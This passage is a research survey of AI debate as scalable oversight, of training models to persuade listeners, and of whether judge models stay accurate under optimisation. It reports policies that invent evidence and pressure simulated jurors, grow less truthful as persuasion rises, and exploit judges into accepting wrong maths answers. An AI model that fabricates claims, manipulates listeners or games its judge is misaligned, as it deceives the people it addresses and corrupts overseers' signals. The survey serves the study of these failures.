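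Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because Bob has already beaten her first answer, so her only safe opening is a destination that he can't improve on.

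The judge never sees a full comparison of Alaska and Bali, let alone of every other place. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't assess a champion's move, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which questions a judge could answer with the help of perfect debaters. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. By itself, it can answer only fairly easy questions. If one model gives it a solution to check, it can also answer questions in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. With two debaters and enough turns, it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount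 of memory, however long it took. One example is who would win a game of Go, with a limit on the number of turns, if both sides played perfectly.

Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. Bob challenges her, so she has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 above 50. To make her total add up, she has to lie about one half, perhaps by claiming 11 primes above 50. Bob picks that half, and she has to split it again. After about seven rounds she is defending a single number, such as 91, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. For the numbers up to a billion billion, about 60 rounds would be enough.

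The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption of unlimited computing power by describing games in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited.

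The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the question breaks down into parts that a fixed rule can recombine. Addition does that for primes, but a letter can be unkind even if each of its sentences is kind. For reasons like these, Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They worried that people might judge an argument by whether they already agreed with its conclusion, and that many weak pieces of evidence might not reduce to one decisive point. They also admitted that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

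"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images, not language. A small network that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit, one of them truthfully, and took turns revealing six pixels to the network. The truthful program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them, whereas a language model can easily make up a statistic.

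### Who speaks and who earns what

Later researchers have used several versions of the game, along with a one-sided comparison called consultancy.

| Protocol | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | One model's case for one answer, often with replies to the judge's questions |
| Two assigned sides | Two models' cases for opposing answers |
| Proposal and critique | An answer and a critic's response to it |
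| Proposal, critique and rebuttal | The same, plus the proposer's reply to the critic |

Assigning sides suits experiments with two possible answers, because one debater is always assigned the correct one. In training, a model has to write its own answer, so it works better to have one model propose an answer and another critique it. Comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge without an opponent, shows how much the opponent adds. In most studies the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, like an assistant that misleads as often as it informs.

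For their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues had a judge model vote eight times on whether the proposer's answer was correct:

proposer's reward = votes for the proposer ÷ 8

critic's reward = 1 − proposer's reward

If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but each side still loses every vote the other gains. In the version with a rebuttal, the proposer's answer and its rebuttal receive the same reward.

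Kenton and colleagues tried two instructions for the critic. In one, they asked it to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws. In the other, they asked it to make the strongest case against the answer. Both versions used the same reward, which would give a critic almost nothing for honestly confirming a correct answer. Training with this reward reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems, but the critic gets as much reward for discrediting a good answer as for exposing a bad one.

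### A critic reads reply B

Suppose a judge that knows little about teeth votes 6 to 2 that reply B is a good letter to send, so B earns 0.75. A critic then points out that most people who skip check-ups for two years don't lose a tooth, and that a frightened friend may put off the visit for even longer. If four votes change, B drops to 0.25 and the critic earns 0.75. A version of B that kept the offer to come along but dropped the statistic would give the critic less to attack, and might keep its six votes. Group-relative training would then reinforce that version, without anyone having to foresee the claim about tooth loss and write a criterion for it.

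The proposer could undo this by replying that a large national survey found exactly this rate of tooth loss. In theory, the critic would ask which survey, and the argument would continue until it reached something the judge could check. But if the judge can't look anything up, it has two confident claims and no good way to choose between them.

The result also depends on how the judge treats a proven error. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if one flaw is exposed, however many good points it has made, because otherwise a single line of argument couldn't settle the whole question. For reply B, this has the same effect as the rule that caps the score of any letter with a false claim. A judge that weighs the whole letter might accept the objection and still prefer B for its kindness. Reply A contains nothing false, so an honest critic could only call it plain, but a critic trained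 to win might invent a fault.

### When only the debaters can read the story

To test debate, researchers needed questions with known answers that a judge couldn't work out alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

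Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, so they had little need for an opponent to expose false arguments.

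*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories and got much better results from language models. In the main tests, each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
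| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different persuasive skill, with language models as judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is probably the best early evidence that lies are harder to defend against an opponent, because choosing the most persuasive of several arguments is a mild form of what training would do.

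In debates about the stories, the honest side had an advantage that it wouldn't have in an argument about teeth, because software marked every genuine quotation and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Khan and colleagues write that without this tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct.

### When the judge can see everything

A judge that can't read the story will obviously benefit from hearing about it, but debate may not help a judge that has all the information and reasons less well than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, and the judges ranged from a small open model to Gemini 1.5 Pro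 itself.

Debate beat consultancy overall, but it beat a judge answering alone less consistently. On the three tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, although giving the judge the article worked even better. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate slightly helped one of the two mid-strength judges and made no significant difference to the other. It made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

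Consultancy is also a weak baseline when a coin toss decides whether the consultant must argue for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant defended the answer the model would have chosen itself, which was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges believed this consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent also argued, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. That may be worthwhile in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

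*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and did not force any of them to lie. The proposer wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the critic could agree or disagree. The paper's accuracy measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the problem.

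| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

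The range for the first pair comes from two different instructions to the judge. The last two results are indistinguishable from zero.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. With only five pairs, it is hard to know whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking mattered more, or whether both problems reflect weaker models.

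In the three successes, the judge's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's, so the critic's own verdict would have been about as good. That is presumably because nobody had trained these critics to win. Once a critic gets more reward for attacking good answers, its verdict is no longer very useful, and the developer needs a judge that can tell a real flaw from an invented one. Elasky and colleagues didn't test that case.

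They found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. These results fit badly with the theory, in which having many turns lets the judge decide harder questions. Perhaps one objection was enough for these questions, or perhaps models that haven't trained for debate don't know how to use a second turn. In either case, a developer who wants a reward for each answer could start with a single critique, which takes much less compute than a full debate.

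### Judges who have already made up their minds

The science-fiction stories were unfamiliar, so judges had no opinion to defend. Irving and colleagues had worried about the opposite case, where a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied that case with 507 people and ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft. In the main debate test, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

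Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group had started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above chance. When several people's answers were pooled, with more weight for confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

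Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the results for model judges matter more for setting rewards. Five larger models were already right 85% to 93% of the time before reading the debates, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found that debate worked better than consultancy for human judges and for every type of model judge it tested. The evidence on model judges therefore conflicts, and a developer would have to test the particular judge before relying on it.

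### When neither side is lying

All these experiments had an answer key, but the holiday question doesn't, because it mixes fact with taste. Debate is a good way to bring up facts, such as whether the passport will arrive in time, but whether glaciers are better than beaches depends on the traveller. If Alice argues for glaciers and Bob for beaches without either saying anything false, they are competing to persuade, and the central claim about lies gives no reason to expect the better answer to win.

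The same distinction applies to the letters about the dentist. A critic can show that the statistic is false, but no hidden fact determines whether 180 warm words are better than 60 plain ones. Michael and colleagues point out that the right answer here depends on the judge's situation, values and goals. The debaters would need to know these or ask about them, and a skilled debater might persuade the judge to see the question in a way that goes against the judge's interests.

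In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The questions had no answer key, so the researchers could measure which debater won but not the judge's accuracy.

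When a model learned that the judge was likely to disagree with its view, it often chose to defend the judge's side, but it rarely switched without that information. The second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models when it could read the first speaker's argument before replying. Having both sides write at the same time, and swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments, removes that advantage.

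Models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying, meaning arguing against one's own view, is harder. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the writer believed, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. A simpler explanation for the wins may be that language models learn from similar data and often share opinions, so a model that argued for its own view may often have been arguing for the judge's view as well. When both sides wrote at once, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side on a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each took. A policy trained on those verdicts would mostly learn the judge's existing opinions.

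## The view that the score should be the effect on the listener

Some researchers would reward the policy for changing the listener, because a judge who agreed with one side all along can give the same verdict as a judge who changed their mind. They measure what the listener believed before and after the conversation and score the policy on the difference, or they score it on what the listener did next.

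People often talk to get something done. A salesperson wants a sale, a counsellor hopes a client will drink less, and a friend writes to get someone to book a dentist appointment. If developers can count the results, they don't have to decide whether 180 warm words are better than 60 plain ones. If plain letters get more people to the dentist, the policy will learn to write plain letters. It could also discover an approach nobody would have thought to put in a rubric.

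The argument is most convincing when the listener wants the same result as the speaker. Someone who keeps putting off a check-up may be grateful for a letter that gets them to go. But a salesperson also succeeds by selling a warranty to a customer who doesn't need it, and that sale counts the same in the sales figures as one to a customer who does.

### Measuring a change of mind

An appointment may be weeks away, so researchers usually measure opinions instead. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to the model, and rate it again. Their ratings may shift for other reasons, perhaps because the first question made them think, so researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that has no persuasive conversation.

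effect = average final rating after the conversation − average final rating in the control group

Suppose ratings in both groups start at 50 and end at 62 in the first group and 53 in the control group. The conversation gets credit for 9 of the 12 points the first group gained, because the control group gained 3.

This gives one average for a large group of people, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each conversation. Nobody can tell how much of one person's 12-point change came from the model. Group-relative training would help, because subtracting the group's average removes whatever would have happened anyway. But it needs several attempts to persuade the same listener from the same starting point, and a person can't forget one attempt before the next. Researchers get around this by training a network to predict belief change, or by using a simulated listener that they can reset.

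### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of the first approach. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

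The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted how much a participant's belief would change, given the conversation so far. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For closed models such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from.

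The reward model selected replies but didn't update the policy. This is best-of-*n* sampling, which Gao and colleagues used to study over-optimisation, and 12 candidates per turn is a mild amount of it. The result shows that a network can predict belief change well enough to pick better replies, but not what would happen if a policy trained against those predictions for thousands of steps. The researchers did update the open models by training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

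### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight sets of instructions for the persuading models. The most effective set, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked worse than the basic instruction, and personalising the arguments added less than one point.

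A language model with web search then checked 466,769 claims. Its accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
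| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Largest Llama told to make up information | −0.73 | −2.51 |

The first and third changes made the models more persuasive and less accurate. In the conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points. In those conversations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in an average conversation.

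The last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. Telling the model to make things up increased the share of false claims but didn't make the model more persuasive. (The small drop in persuasiveness could be due to chance.) Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, offers a possible explanation. A model that tries to supply more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

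That is better than a preference for falsehoods, but it wouldn't prevent training from reinforcing false claims. A reply with eight true claims and two false ones may earn a high reward because it contains ten claims, and training then makes every token in it more probable, including those in the false claims.

### Training against a simulated listener

The second approach replaces the human listener with a language model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its version on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about how a sender can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to provide.

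The sender doesn't have to lie. Suppose each person in a group of friends thinks they have a 30% chance of tooth decay, and will book an appointment only if the chance is at least 50%. A perfect test would find decay in 30% of them, and only those friends would book. Now suppose the sender instead offers a rougher test that flags everyone with decay and three in seven of those without it. Half of the 60% it flags have decay, so a flagged friend who understands the test puts the chance at 50% and books. The sender gets twice as many bookings as with the perfect test, without telling anyone anything false.

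The friends' beliefs still average 30%, because 60% of them now believe there is a 50% chance and the other 40% know the chance is zero. The sender can't change the average belief of rational listeners who understand how it chooses information, but it can choose how their beliefs are spread around that average. Language models, like people, are less consistent than this, so a policy may be able to push their beliefs in whichever direction is rewarded.

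Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to argue for claims taken from collections of human debates and arguments. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model served as the listener and chose one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward was how far the listener's position moved towards supporting the claim. The listener's parameters stayed fixed throughout.

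The table shows how far the persuader moved three different listeners on the seven-point scale in three rounds, before and after group-relative training.

| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1.34 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The improvement carried over to the two unfamiliar listeners, so the policy hadn't only learned the weaknesses of one model. But the choice of listener affected the scores far more than the training did. The untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama, so a developer who trained against Mistral would see high scores even from a fairly poor persuader.

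Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers generally found the simulated listener's changes of position reasonable in direction and size. This is useful evidence that the listener wasn't behaving randomly, but the reviewers were judging its reactions rather than being persuaded themselves.

### Three questions after every turn

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which turn changed the listener's mind. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced PROBE-RPO, which adds a reward after each turn.

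The listener is a fixed Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and a hidden psychological profile. In one scenario, the policy plays a hospital's chief medical officer, who has to persuade Marcus Webb, the head of critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol he helped develop. Webb secretly fears that a change will reopen the review of two past complications, and he becomes more stubborn at any hint of an administrative motive. The policy has to find this out by talking to him.

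After each of the listener's replies, a program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener model three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the persuader understand what actually worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", which gives a number from −1 to 1. It averages the three numbers and discards the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation.

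turn reward = (new average − previous average) ÷ 2

If the average rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the reward for that turn is 0.3, and a later fall back to −0.2 gives a reward of −0.3. The turn rewards add up to half the difference between the last average and the first, so the policy can't increase its total reward just by making the conversation longer.

The end of the conversation earns a larger reward.

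| Listener's decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts | 3 |
| Accepts if one outside fact checks out | 1 |
| Reaches no decision | −1 |
| Refuses | −3 |

A separate judge model adds a score from −2 to 2 for the persuader's strategy, such as asking about concerns before arguing. The turn rewards count at half weight, so together they can add or subtract at most 0.5.

Even this small amount helps. Without turn rewards, the policy learned nothing from 21% of groups because every conversation in the group got the same final reward. Adding turn rewards let the policy learn from most such groups.

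Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on 120 new scenarios.

| Reward used in training | Accepted | Accepted with a condition | Undecided | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Final decision | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Final decision and judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Turn rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
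| All three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

The full method won complete acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without turn rewards. It did this mainly by getting undecided listeners to decide, and refusals also rose, from 4.2% to 9.2%.

Turn rewards alone worked badly because making a listener more receptive isn't the same as getting them to accept. The researchers labelled the persuasive moves in 5,108 messages and found no correlation between a move's effect on the turn reward and its effect on acceptance. Open questions about the listener's concerns raised the turn reward most, but had no significant effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and when, raised acceptance most but had the worst effect on the turn reward. When the researchers doubled the weight of the turn rewards, the best version left listeners just as favourable on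 average, but only 30.0% accepted. Even a direct reading of the listener's state is therefore a proxy if the aim is to get a decision.

The trained policy learned to start with questions and then move on to practical plans. The prompt told every persuader to "diagnose first", and the judge rewarded doing so, although Liu and colleagues say that the policy acquired this pattern without explicit instruction. Training usefully made the policy better at following this advice, but the policy didn't discover the advice from the listener's reactions alone.

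The policy also worked on listeners that weren't used in training. On a smaller set of 60 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 45%. But all the listeners were models. The results also don't show how AI compares with expert human persuaders, or whether success in tests carries over to real campaigns and sales.

### When the false claim works

The main objection to scoring persuasion by its effect is that it rewards whatever works, including lies, threats and guilt. The acceptance reward doesn't depend on whether Webb's patients would be better off or whether the chief medical officer told him the truth.

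Suppose reply B's invented statistic about tooth loss frightens the friend into booking, and each reply raises a simulated friend's chance of booking by the amount shown below. The third column shows the advantage each reply would get in group-relative training.

| Reply | Rise in chance of booking | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −1.4 |
| B without the false claim | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.0 |

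Most of B's success comes from its warmth. The lie adds only 0.05, but that is enough to make B the most strongly reinforced letter. Nobody in this set-up gains anything by pointing out the false claim, whereas a debate critic would.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection with court cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The policy played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. A larger language model played a juror and, after each of three turns, reported the probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format.

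With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, a 4-billion-parameter policy initially raised the juror's probability by 49 points. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points, to 96% on average, so the final probabilities for weak and strong cases could have differed very little. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. With a neutral juror, the policy invented claims less often, but still did so in 73% of trials by the end of training. It also put more direct pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

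Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward didn't depend on whether the policy used these methods or made things up, so the policy could use whichever was easier to learn.

Some of the inventions may have been honest mistakes. As training went on, the policy became worse at identifying invented evidence when the researchers asked about it. But training it to identify inventions almost perfectly barely reduced its use of dishonest or coercive methods. Being able to identify a false claim wasn't enough to stop the policy from making it while the reward still favoured doing so.

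El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a less consistent pattern. They told two models to stay truthful and trained them to imitate whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred, in sales, elections and social media. After training, both models won more readers on social media, but the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% for the first model and fell from 7.8% to 6.6% for the second. In sales, the first model misrepresented products more often, but its sales barely rose. Training for an audience can clearly make a model less truthful, but these results don't show that a model always wins its audience through falsehood.

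Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with people also found no persuasive benefit from falsehood as such. The Old Bailey trials may have come out differently because the supply of facts was limited. A model discussing taxes can usually find another true claim, whereas a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence soon has to repeat it or invent something. Model jurors may also be easier to deceive than people. Either way, a developer can't assume that honest arguments will be more persuasive than dishonest ones.

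### Penalising falsehood

The obvious fix is to have a program subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply makes a false claim. With a penalty of 0.3, reply B's reward falls from 0.30 to 0. The version without the statistic keeps its reward of 0.25 and now gets the highest advantage, 1.3, while B gets −1.1. The policy would learn to be warm without lying, as long as the program detects the lies.

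*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by its effect on the listener instead of counting false sentences. In one of its tasks, a seller knows five facts about a house and tries to persuade a buyer to view it. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each fact before and after the conversation.

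deception = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of seller's messages

Suppose the true risk of losing a tooth after two missed years is 5%, and the friend guesses 10% before reading reply B and 60% afterwards. The friend's error has grown from 5 percentage points to 55. A letter that told only true stories about people who lost teeth might have the same effect. This measure would then penalise the letter, even though a fact-checker would pass each sentence.

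The measure also matched human ratings of deception better than four alternatives did. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. When the researchers trained a model with this measure as a penalty, deception in the house task was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-trained model. But the trained model also scored lower on the task itself, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, although scores varied a lot between conversations.

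Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They subtracted 0.3 from the score for each dishonest or coercive method that a judge model detected, from a list of 11. The penalty cut the use of these methods by more than half, but training then improved the policy's ability to change the juror's belief by only about a quarter. Without the penalty, training improved this ability by three quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one. First training the policy on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini improved both results.

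The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The same model served as juror and detector, so a falsehood it missed could raise the reward and escape the penalty. Simply telling the policy which methods to avoid worked much less well. The policy used the forbidden methods even though its reasoning correctly identified them as forbidden.

A penalty for falsehood also works only if someone knows the truth. Claims are easy to check against a seller's five facts or a list of trial evidence, but a letter about whether to leave a job has few facts to check. A speaker can also pressure someone unfairly without creating a false belief, for example by reminding a grieving person that their mother would have wanted them to agree.

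### Asking the listener later

Another reply is to reward only changes that the listener would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person supports what happened when they look back on it with the preferences they have by then. A sale that the customer later regrets would fail this test, but an unwelcome push to see the dentist might pass. The definition doesn't specify how or when to find out what the person thinks. For simplicity, the paper evaluates endorsement at one fixed time, but it mentions that researchers could require it over a longer period.

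*RLHS* (2025) offers a practical version called hindsight simulation. After a user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product, a model simulates what happens next. The user, or a model playing the user, rates the advice only after seeing whether the product met their needs. Users usually give thumbs-up ratings before they know this, so those ratings can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. Hindsight ratings should not reward a chatbot for overselling a product, as long as the simulation correctly predicts that the product will disappoint.

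The score also depends on what the listener is told and asked. Suppose the friend reads reply B, goes to the dentist and has a small cavity filled. If a researcher asks, "Are you glad you went?", the friend will probably say yes, and the reply will score well despite its false statistic. If the researcher first reveals that the statistic was invented and then asks, "Are you glad the letter said that?", the friend may well say no. A developer who wants endorsement to rule out lying therefore has to detect the lie and tell the listener about it.

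The conversation may also change the person who later judges it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a system that influences its users' views on what counts as manipulation, so that they come to accept being tricked as legitimate persuasion. Their endorsement would be sincere, but it would result from the influence it was supposed to check. One safeguard would be to ask people beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept, although someone who learns something important may have good reason to change their mind about that too.

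*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that it is already fairly simple to reward a system for influencing people in a chosen way, and much harder to stop it from causing unwanted influence as a side effect. A developer can count how many friends book a dentist appointment after receiving a letter, but it is harder to notice that the letters have also made them more afraid of the dentist or less willing to trust the friend who wrote.

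## Does a judge model stay accurate when another model trains against it?

Most of the methods described so far depend on a judge model. The judge marks answers against a rubric, picks the winner of a debate, or detects the lies that a penalty is meant to discourage. Developers usually choose a judge by testing how often it agrees with experts on a fixed set of answers. During training, however, the answers shift towards whatever the judge scores highly.

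People who favour judge models expect better judges to solve this problem, since a judge that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer to exploit. Critics expect the policy to learn to exploit whatever mistakes remain. Karpathy's objection to reward models, that the policy exploits a new flaw each time developers fix one, applies here too. If that is right, a judge that is correct 92% of the time is much less useful than it sounds, because training will push the policy towards the 8% of cases the judge gets wrong.

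### Approval without accuracy

Researchers can test this cleanly on school mathematics, which isn't open-ended, by hiding the correct answers from the judge and using them to check its verdicts. Wang (2026) did this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training two small policies on word problems. The judge read each problem and solution, and the reward was its confidence that the final answer was correct. The table shows the smaller policy's results on 200 problems it hadn't trained on, before training and after 150 steps.

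| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge stayed much more accurate, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 16% at the start of training to 47% late in training. One wrong answer it accepted had every step right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Size doesn't reliably predict accuracy under this training, since two judges of similar size from other developers ended up accepting 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

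When Wang rewarded the true answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no clear gain even then, so the 7B judge may not have caused its flat result. The falls under the weaker judges are harder to attribute to anything but the judges, and Kenton and colleagues saw a similar decline with an unaided judge in their debate experiments.

### Checking the judge with a stronger panel

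Medical advice has no answer key, so Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI checked their judge with stronger models. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and another on about 19,800 science prompts. A single judge supplied the reward, using rubrics from RubricHub. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the training, then marked answers to 300 other prompts in each field against the same kind of rubric.

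The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in their rubric experiments, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. The difference looked smaller when medical experts supplied the labels. The weak judge had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, about the same as the members of the panel.

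To follow what happened next, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ(*w* × *N* × *J*) ÷ Σ(*w* × *N*)

The sums run over every criterion of every prompt. *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise.

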